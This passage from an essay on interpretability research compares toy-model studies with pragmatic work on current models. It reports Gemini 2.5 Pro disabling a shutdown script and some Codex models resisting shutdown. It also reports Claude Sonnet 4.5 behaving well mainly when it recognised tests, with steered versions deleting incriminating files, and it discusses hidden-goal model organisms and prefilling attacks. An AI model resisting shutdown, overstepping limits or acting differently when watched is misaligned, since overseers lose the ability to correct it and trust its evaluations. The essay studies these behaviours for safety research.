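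He also acknowledged the limits of this work. He guessed that none of the Fourier method would generalize to other problems, though some insights and the general mindset would, and added, "Modular addition is weird!" He was less excited about algorithmic problems than about some other kinds of interpretability work. He warned that it is difficult to build a toy model that captures a real puzzle, because someone has to identify which traits of the large model matter and keep only those.

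His argument therefore supports building toy models to explain something much more than it supports solving one algorithmic task after another. His own list of suggestions included such tasks, among them sorting lists, finding the larger of two numbers and adding five-digit numbers, but these make more sense as exercises.

### Peas, mice and hawkweed

Casper wrote in his fifth post that people who solve toy interpretability problems by hand should not expect this to help with real ones, any more than solving toy programming puzzles by hand would help to automate programming. A commenter thought this far too strong, replying that understanding small mechanisms can pay off in ways that are hard to predict, and that in "a huge number of cases in science" toy problems had led to theories that helped with real ones.

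Casper replied that he had "no qualms" about the history. He objected that these toy problems differ in kind from real ones because they are fundamentally more tractable. He said nobody would call it progress towards automatic programming if people wrote out simple search algorithms and studied them. He added that toy work should eventually lead to tools that compete with those engineers already use, and that he had seen no clear trend in that direction in six years of circuits research.

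Most of the disagreement is about whether a toy network is simple in the right way. A commentary called *The Pea the Mouse and the LLM* argues that small networks are to machine learning what Mendel's peas were to genetics. Mendel chose peas because he could isolate their traits, cross the plants and count the offspring, which revealed a deep regularity. The commentary also recalls a reporter asking Judah Folkman what it meant that his drugs had cured cancer in mice. Folkman replied that he could probably cure you if you were a mouse with cancer.

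Toy networks easily meet the first condition, since researchers can isolate, alter and count everything in them. But findings from peas applied to other species only because those species inherit traits by the same mechanism. When Mendel later crossed hawkweeds, he did not find the pattern he had seen in peas. Botanists eventually discovered that hawkweeds mostly produce seeds without fertilization, which Mendel could not have learned by studying peas more carefully.

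A toy transformer and a language model both have attention heads and MLP layers, and similar optimizers train them. There is therefore reason to expect findings about those parts, or about how training shapes them, to carry over. That reason does not apply to findings that come from the task, because a language model learns from a vast range of text and the toy learns from one rule. The trigonometry comes from the task, while competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits is more the first kind of finding. So the analogy with Mendel's peas supports some toy research, but it gives no way to predict which networks will differ from the toys as hawkweeds differed from peas.

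Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends theory but shares some of Casper's impatience. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he compares people who see no need for a theory of how AI models work to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. He also wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, rather than only toy problems in the hope that someone else will put the methods to better use.

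### Practice for newcomers

The argument that toy networks help train researchers requires the least of the networks themselves. A learner can train one on modest hardware, know the rule it should follow and find out fairly soon whether an explanation holds up. Bau Lab, a university research group that was still running its *Mech Interp Puzzles* in 2026, releases a small trained network each month with starter code and asks people to recover its algorithm. In one puzzle the network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and in another it finds the largest number in a list.

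The findings of such an exercise don't have to be new or apply to any other network. Physics students practise on frictionless slopes, and this is accepted as part of their training. But the defence implies that people who start this way go on to do useful work on larger models, and ideally do it better than people who trained on something else.

If many published toy studies began as exercises, their number is also a poor guide to what experienced researchers consider important, which partly weakens the complaint about the field's priorities. But beginners who have seen only networks with a neat answer may still learn to expect one.

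### Climbing from small models

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that researchers should still aim to understand neural networks fully, starting with small models and working up. He says they would learn a great deal about how to build an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

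Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the resulting picture may be wrong. A proper debugger can reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were false. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's, so he wants safety researchers to know why their methods work, not just that they work now.

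Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. For example, they can replace a neuron's activations with the values an explanation predicts and see whether the model gets worse. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and others can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He says this creates an incentive problem, because a more rigorous result often looks no more impressive than an older, looser one.

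His main evidence is an experiment that he and others at OpenAI had published the month before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary (dense) network, nearly every weight is nonzero, and a single neuron may take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers kept only the largest weights after each training step and gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then had only a few connections to trace.

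They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the model was using them.

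The researchers then worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The quotation-mark circuit has two neurons in an early layer, one that detects any opening quote and one that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Gao contrasts this with the indirect-object circuit, which has 26 whole attention heads of 64 channels each and does not explain what the MLP layers contribute.

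The circuit for nested lists is more revealing. To determine whether a list should end in one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nested list has two open brackets among ten tokens and a flat list has one. The averages are 0.2 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average drops to 0.1, and the model would be expected to wrongly close only one bracket. A stray open bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

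Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the model, and both worked. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which the researchers had not analysed. This counters the complaint that interpretability only explains behaviour after the fact, because they used a mechanism found in one model to predict a fault, then found the same fault in others. However, the dense models were also small, and counting brackets is very different from the behaviour that worries safety researchers.

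### A different kind of toy

Unlike ordinary algorithmic toys, these models learned to predict Python code in general, so the researchers had to find each circuit inside a network that was also doing many other things. But a person could still program each task in a line or two, and the researchers chose the three circuits "for their apparent simplicity", so Casper's objection to hand-picked tasks still applies.

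The researchers also introduced a new kind of selection by making the network itself easier to read. Casper had asked for something like this in his fifth post, where he complained that AI safety researchers nearly always studied networks after training and seldom designed them to be understandable. Training for sparsity is a legitimate way to get understandable models. But using those models as evidence that ordinary models are understandable requires a further argument that both compute things in the same way.

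Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translated activations between them. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

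Later work confirmed that sparsity helps and showed more clearly how sparse models differ from ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports tests of whether single weights have explanations of their own. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did in sparse models, but not in dense models, which included Pythia-70m, a small language model trained in the ordinary way. The researchers treat sparse models as a place to develop methods now for later use on dense models. This is the ground-truth defence again, and it depends on someone finding a better way to divide dense models into parts.

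Even the sparse models are only partly transparent. The table shows how many connections, or edges, lead from the main parts of each hand-studied circuit to the rest of the network.

| Task | Main parts of the circuit | Edges linking them to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Match the quotation mark | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Close a nested list | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the account |
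| Remember a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

Gao and colleagues thought someone might be able to find the first circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that this would be difficult for the other two. A researcher looking for deception in a model would often face that difficulty, with no neat set of examples to start from.

Computing power is the larger obstacle. Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of the same ability, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team hopes to reach roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to look there for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. It does not expect to build leading models this way. It could also train a sparse counterpart for only a narrow part of a leading model's behaviour, such as deception.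 The team also accepts that more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit how far the method can scale.

### Can anyone understand a whole model?

A commenter on Gao's essay argued that full understanding of an AI system is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about the system. The world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all. Giving the person plenty of time for each question would not help much, because to be certain of an answer they would still have to rule out some hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it wrong.

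Gao could settle for explanations that are merely much more reliable than the alternatives. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this but lost confidence because of complications such as the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. The commenter also asked why the project should be called ambitious if partial explanations are good enough.

This objection is strong against the goal but weaker against the work. Researchers can learn something from an interpretable GPT-1 even if they doubt that GPT-6 can be made interpretable, and the bracket experiment was useful even though no one understood the whole model. The commenter liked most of these research programmes and thought many of them were more likely than other approaches to apply to very different AI systems in the future.

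Another commenter, who sided with Gao, said that "promising" should mean that a line of research could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. On that timescale, it makes sense to start with one-layer networks. Casper told AXRP in 2023 that if highly capable systems might arrive very soon, a lot of people should be working on engineering applications. Progress in AI may speed up this research by automating it, but it also leaves less time to do it.

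## The pragmatic view: toy work must prove its use on current models

Nanda no longer counts small networks among the good places to explore, partly for lack of time. By 2025 he was leading an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and that December the team explained its position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wants things to go well when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would help if AGI came in two to five. It accepts that people with other goals, such as understanding neural networks for its own sake, have less reason to follow all of its advice.

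### From a safety goal to a test

A researcher who follows this approach starts with an idea of how some work could make AGI safer and picks a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a North Star. One example is stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researcher needs a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the goal. For this example, the task could be to find a current model that behaves differently when tested and make it stop. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researcher that the North Star was closer.

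The researcher then tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and moves to complicated ones only if these fail. The team calls this minimalism. They used it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they did not need to examine its activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

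Google DeepMind also lets researchers follow their curiosity for a set period, ideally two weeks, after which they have to look for a proxy task that shows their insight is real. If they can't find one, they may set one more period, but after that they should move on. In one project, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They had the base model generate the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

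### Why toy models are off the list

Open exploration starts without a proxy task, so the team cares a great deal about the choice of setting. It recommends settings that resemble future systems in important ways, such as models that reason at length or real cases of deception by deployed models. It leaves out toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and model organisms, which researchers train to have a worrying trait so that they can study it. The team considers all of these so artificial that a researcher can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise".

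The team says great projects are possible in these settings, but it wants those projects to have a more convincing North Star and proxy task. It also thinks findings about models far from future systems are mostly not useful in themselves. They are usually valuable for showing which methods work, and a new method has to be compared with simpler ones.

Nanda's study of grokking does only moderately well by these rules. It would probably have survived the two-week limit, since he saw the pattern after a week and a half, and his ablations confirmed the explanation's predictions. But it had no proxy task on a current model, which might have been to warn of a sudden new ability while a large language model was still training. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found comes closer, because they used it to predict a fault in other models, but someone would still have to say which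 safety goal it serves.

The exclusion of model organisms is surprising at first, because the team's own examples of good proxy tasks include one. In that study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. A commenter on the essay argued that constructed models will often be better proxies than natural ones, because future systems may scheme in ways that current ones do not. The commenter's example was prefilling, in which a model is forced to continue an answer that begins with words such as "My secret plan is". This may work only because today's models don't try to detect it. Researchers could train a model organism to detect prefilling and test whether the technique is likely to keep working.

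One of the essay's authors replied that model organisms are fine for testing one specific thing, but that researchers should not expect to discover much by exploring them freely. The commenter mostly agreed. The same rule would make sense for toy models. Researchers could still check a method against a known answer, which is the first defence Nanda once gave for toy work, but the rule would count against solving toy networks in the hope of learning something general.

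### Sonnet's perfect score

The team's main example comes from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety document, describes a test with 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example to delete evidence while nobody was logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11%. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

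The researchers used steering vectors to make the model less likely to treat the scenarios as tests. To build one, they ran the model on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. The difference is a direction, *v*, that should roughly represent "fictional as opposed to real". During a test, they changed the model's activations *h* at every token to *h* − α*v*, where α sets the strength. For example, if activations had only two numbers and the prompts gave (3, 1) and (1, 1), *v* would be (2, 0). Subtracting this from an activation of (2.5, 4) at strength 1 gives (0.5, 4), which reduces the part that represents fiction and leaves the rest unchanged.

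They tried 14 vectors. Four came from pairs of prompts and ten from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. All 14 made the model mention testing less often, but their effect on its behavior varied much more, both between vectors and between sets of tests.

| Tests | How often the model mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
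|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's summary says that steering revealed misalignment roughly 8% of the time. Only the most effective vectors reached that rate, and most of the others gave between 1% and 5% or zero. Even with a single vector, 8 cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The figure is therefore more useful as evidence that the perfect score was misleading than as an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

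Steering might also have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. Anthropic checked this partly by steering with ten random features at the same strength. None produced misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to cause them. Anthropic could not rule out that its vectors mixed recognition of tests with something about ethics, although the prompts used to make them did not mention good or bad conduct. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually comes before such an act, and the researchers thought steering might have damaged its ability to reason.

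A model with a known answer could help here. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes training several models that act differently when someone tests them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one that adds type hints, optional notes about the kind of data a program uses, to its Python code only when it treats a conversation as a test. The hints show researchers how the model is treating the conversation, and steering it towards ordinary use made them less common. This supports the method, but only for a harmless habit that the researchers had trained into the model. It also shows that the pragmatic programme needs some artificial models, at least to check its tools.

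### What partial understanding achieved

Anthropic's researchers said they did not understand the mechanism behind the effect. They suspected that recognizing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, and they found no sign of an elaborate plan to deceive. But they still learned, before the model's release, that a reassuring result depended partly on the model recognizing the test. This is good evidence that safety work can benefit from partial understanding. Nanda went further in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the essay came out, and dismissed ambitious reverse engineering as basically useless compared with subtracting the activations for one pair of prompts.

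The case provides much less evidence about toy research. No one tried a method developed on toy models and found that it failed, unless sparse autoencoders count, and even these helped show that features for fake content had grown stronger during training. It also doesn't show whether earlier work on small networks gave researchers the ideas or skills they used. Google DeepMind says that interpretability researchers were the right people for the job because they knew how to work with a model's internals.

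It is also a single success, chosen because it illustrates the argument unusually well. The team acknowledges this and says its real reasons come from many projects. But readers wary of showcase examples from toy models should be equally wary of this one.

The problem it addressed remains. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

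### Newton without a theory of change

In a comment on the essay, Richard Ngo, who had defended curiosity-driven interpretability in 2023, objected to its style of reasoning. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton could not have predicted the impact of mechanics, or Darwin that of evolution, especially before they had their theories. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might never have made their discoveries. Ngo feared that asking researchers to justify their work by its expected impact would steer them away from deep questions.

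Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI. Ngo clarified that he wanted more science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability engineering at best. He worried that it would drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies. For instance, a project to stop models from acting differently when tested could help fix them or just supply better evidence that they need fixing.

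Ngo's appeal to Newton and Darwin has the same selection effect as his earlier appeal to electricity. Google DeepMind concedes that he may be right about breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field should do. They expect too much of it anyway, because researchers enjoy doing it. They describe the two-week limit as a time to decide consciously whether to continue, and say that someone with new ideas or signs of progress may carry on.

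Ngo could have found better support in the essay's main example. The Sonnet project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful before that. Researchers on another project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's usual character. The DeepMind team admits that this project might have failed if it had started with proxy tasks.

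It attributes the exception to the group's good judgement and its early access to new models, where there is a lot to find. That is plausible, but it means the Sonnet case supports studying current models more than it supports starting with a proxy task. The case also gives little support to work on toy models, because the successful curiosity-driven work was on a leading model.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a gentler version of Ngo's argument. David Bau, whose lab publishes the monthly interpretability puzzles, recalls that Venetian glassmakers were producing spectacles when Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass. Galileo built a better one, impressed the Venetian senate by spotting distant ships, and then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing practical to see. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to find out what thinking is. A reader objected that Galileo was pursuing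 the great scientific question of his day, and Bau agreed and added some of that background. The corrected story fits the pragmatic view fairly well, since Galileo had a definite question and used an instrument that had already proved useful for spotting ships. But it also shows how much the DeepMind argument depends on its goal, because someone who mainly wants to know what thinking is has less reason to start from a theory of how AGI goes well.

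### When the proxy becomes the target

A measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every lie that matters. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could diverge from the real goal, or North Star, to test on different kinds of data, and to replace the proxy when it stops tracking that goal. The team does not explain how researchers would know when this had happened, which is hard to tell when the North Star concerns models that do not exist yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

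The team says researchers should try to stop the model from treating the scenarios as tests, but should never aim for a higher rate of misalignment, because that rate is what they are trying to measure. In the Sonnet project, Anthropic set its steering strength by trial and error, "aiming to maximize observable effects" without making the model incoherent. If those effects included misaligned actions, the procedure was biased towards finding them.

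Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, arguing that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also produce success there but fail on the real target. A steering vector that changes behaviour lets researchers control the model, but it may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use. They would want the same vector to work across different kinds of data. The Sonnet results are mixed on that test, but they are hard to interpret because a well-behaved model would show no misconduct on the financial-crime tests even if the steering had succeeded.

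This is a good argument for more demanding proxy tasks, but hardly one for returning to toy models. An explanation of modular addition also has to carry over to language models, and the gap is larger than it is for proxy tasks.

### A second streetlight?

Proxy tasks are open to the same suspicion as toy tasks, because researchers choose them partly for their measurable results. One commenter on the essay accepted the comparison and advised looking for lost keys under the lamp post first, because you will find them faster if they are there.

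This advice is good only if the keys are likely enough to be under the lamp. Suppose that searching under the lamp takes one hour, searching the dark park takes 20, and the keys are certainly in one of the two places. If there is a 10% chance that they are under the lamp, starting there takes 19 hours on average, and starting in the park takes 20.1. If the chance is only 2%, starting under the lamp is slower, at 20.6 hours against about 20. The break-even point is just under 5%. The advice also assumes that the searcher leaves the lamp after an hour, and the two-week limit is meant to ensure this.

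Choosing a task because its result is measurable is different from choosing it because it is solvable. A measurable task can show that a method does not work, as the DeepMind team's own proxy tasks did when the results led the team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Casper's complaint about hand-picked tasks largely does not apply to a proxy task chosen in advance based on a safety goal.

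The protection is weaker for exploratory projects, because Google DeepMind allows researchers to choose the proxy task after they have their insight. This leaves room for the selective reporting that Casper suspected in toy work. The DeepMind team recognizes a similar problem in one of its examples, where researchers found features that seemed to track whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have refused. The team notes that there are many ways to cheat on such a task, and it trusts this result mainly because the researchers found the features without looking for anything related to refusal. Reporting failed proxy tasks would be a further safeguard.

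The team usually recommends waiting when the available proxies are very poor. It thinks deception in future models that might reason in vectors instead of words is extremely important, but difficult to study productively while nobody knows what those models will look like. Waiting is sensible if good proxies appear before the danger does. But if a trait emerges only in models that are already dangerous, researchers may have nothing to practise on beforehand except models they built to imitate it.

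## Were the toy networks really understood?

Critics, defenders and pragmatists disagree about what toy networks are good for, but they mostly talk as if researchers fully understood them. Casper thought that Nanda and colleagues had left little room for doubt about how their network worked. Critics rely on this assumption when they argue that toy work succeeded because the tasks were easy, and defenders rely on it because they want known answers to check new methods against. Later researchers have re-examined some of the best-known cases and found them less tidy than the original papers suggested.

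### A second way to add

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds two angles on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this the clock algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. In a standard transformer, how much each number contributes to the next step depends on the input. When the researchers fixed the attention so that both numbers always contributed equally, the network still reached 100% accuracy, but this small change seemed to make it use a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm.

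Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. A clock network then multiplies their coordinates to get the sum of the two angles. A pizza network averages the coordinates instead, which gives the point halfway between the two numbers. This point usually lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. It can do this by doubling the midpoint's angle, since the two ends of a line then give the same result. The network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and neurons that replace negative values with zero can easily compute absolute values.

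The seven-position dial used earlier shows how this works. The midpoint of 5 and 4 has coordinates (−0.56, −0.70), which is an angle of about 231 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 463 degrees, or 103 after subtracting a full turn. That is two steps round the dial, and 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 51 degrees, directly opposite the first angle, and doubling it also gives 103.

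Averaging works poorly when two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. At a single frequency with *k* = 1, the pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(π(*a*−*b*)/7)|. The table shows the effect on four pairs that all have the answer 2. The lead is the right answer's score minus the runner-up's.

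| Sum | Difference *a*−*b* | Pizza factor | Lead in a clock network | Lead in a pizza network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 6 + 3 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

A difference of 4 also gives a factor of 0.22, because two numbers four steps apart in one direction are three apart in the other. The clock score depends only on the sum, so its lead is the same in every row.

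Using several frequencies helps because numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut their pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network scored 91.4% and the clock network scored 100%.

The researchers used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of numbers with the same difference, relative to how much it varies over all pairs. It is low in a pizza network, where the difference largely determines the score. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their example clock network. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's embedding affects a score in the same way as a small change to the second's. Averaging treats the two numbers alike and multiplication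 generally does not, so gradient symmetricity was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network.

The researchers then trained many networks with attention settings in between. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became more flexible, and wider networks needed more flexibility to switch. The researchers attribute the effect of width to the MLP gaining more strength than attention as a network widens, which favours pizza, the algorithm that relies less on attention.

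These experiments also show that a wrong explanation can fit the data well. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, but the clock formula still explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar check on artificial data, in which the waves of the clock algorithm explained 81% of the variance in pure pizza scores and the pizza formula did equally well on pure clock scores. Nanda and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 95%, for their network, but such a figure is less decisive when a rival algorithm would also have scored well.

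A bigger gap has received less attention. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles. Among networks with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these networks for later. Their criterion for a circle was strict and many of their attention settings were unusual, so the share might be higher for ordinary transformers. But they showed that a network could learn one of the simplest tasks in the field without using either of the algorithms they could explain.

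### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have since argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the clock and the pizza are less different than they look. They compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder gives a list of possible numbers, and only one number is on both lists.

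In their account, neurons at each frequency produce an approximate list of this kind. On the dial of seven, the answers with positive scores for 5 + 4 are 1, 2 and 3 at *k* = 1, and 2, 5 and 6 at *k* = 2. Only 2 is in both groups. The number of frequencies a network needs to single out one answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found the predicted pattern in networks of one to four layers, with and without attention.

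This account covers more networks than either of the earlier ones, partly because it is less detailed. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write in different ways. Two networks could follow the same general plan but compute each list differently, and Zhong and colleagues had been trying to describe that computation.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and denied that there were two mechanisms. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published and examined the values going into each group of neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, these values formed the same filled disc of midpoints, though a clock network should have produced a circle. The researchers concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not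 occur naturally in practice".

The researchers also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pairs of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. The designs with fixed and flexible attention differed by only 0.03 on a measure of the distance between distributions. Each differed by at least 0.17 from a design that received the two numbers side by side instead of adding their embeddings. In that design, the values formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which has a point for every combination of two angles. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so the researchers regard all four designs as variations on one solution.

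Their own appendix complicates this conclusion. They found a "very strong difference" in gradient symmetricity between networks with fixed and flexible attention, although the two groups overlapped. A few neurons in the networks with flexible attention also carried the product term that the clock algorithm requires. Some networks do have outputs without the pizza factor. The modular addition networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* had distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, which is more clock-like than Zhong's clock network. The evidence supports a family of closely related solutions better than a single algorithm.

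Researchers were also still working out what the neurons do. Zhong and colleagues had run every possible input through the MLP and confirmed that it doubles the midpoint's angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that this shows what the MLP computes but not how. They found that its neurons carry out something like numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, published in February 2026, still set out to explain exactly how neurons with single frequencies combine into one algorithm. It also suggests that the choice of frequencies seems arbitrary because the random starting weights determine which ones become dominant during training.

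None of this overturns the finding that Nanda's network relied on a handful of frequencies, since deleting those frequencies ruined its performance and deleting others did not. The dispute is about how networks combine *a* and *b*, the step Nanda had found hardest. The original evidence was also weakest there, because the formula for single neurons fitted many of them only loosely. Nanda and colleagues identified the right frequencies and gave a plausible but incomplete account of how the network used them.

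### Two complete explanations of one task

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, where every step can be undone. Another example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. One rearrangement followed by another has the same effect as some single rearrangement, and a network can learn to predict which one. There are 14,400 possible pairs, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

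In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve such tasks with matrices, which are grids of numbers. The network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the two matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. To score a possible answer, it applies the reverse of that answer and adds up the diagonal of the result. With ordinary five-by-five matrices, this total is the number of objects that end up where they started. The right answer returns all five objects to their places and scores 5, while an answer wrong by one swap scores 3. The network used a more compact four-by-four version, in which these scores are 4 and 2. If the matrices stand for rotations, the total is twice the cosine in the Fourier algorithm, so modular addition is a special case.

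Chughtai and colleagues supported this claim in much the same way that Nanda had supported the Fourier algorithm. The four-by-four matrices, together with a signal for whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Keeping only that part of the scores lowered the test loss by 70%. They wrote of "reverse engineering the employed algorithm completely".

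Later that year, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) also reported that they had completely reverse engineered networks trained on S5, but described a different algorithm. In their account, the network works by elimination. Each neuron corresponds to a set of rearrangements, such as the 24 that move the second object to the fourth place. If the combined rearrangement belongs to the set, the contributions of the two inputs cancel and the neuron does not fire. Otherwise it can fire, which raises the scores of answers outside the set. With enough such neurons, only one answer has a high score.

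Two teams had therefore claimed complete explanations of the same task and disagreed about the algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both had identified real structure but missed how it fitted together. The four-by-four matrices move five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the objects rearranges those points. With four objects, the points would be the corners of a tetrahedron. The network has neurons for all 25 ordered pairs of points. This explains why Chughtai's team saw matrices. Stander's team saw sets because each point stays in place under some rearrangements and moves under others.

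The new account also explained why networks learned one of S5's two four-by-four versions much more often than the other, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues showed that the version learned more often needs at least 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test whether their explanation was more complete, Wu and colleagues used it to prove how accurate each network was. This requires a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of them and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only lower the guaranteed accuracy.

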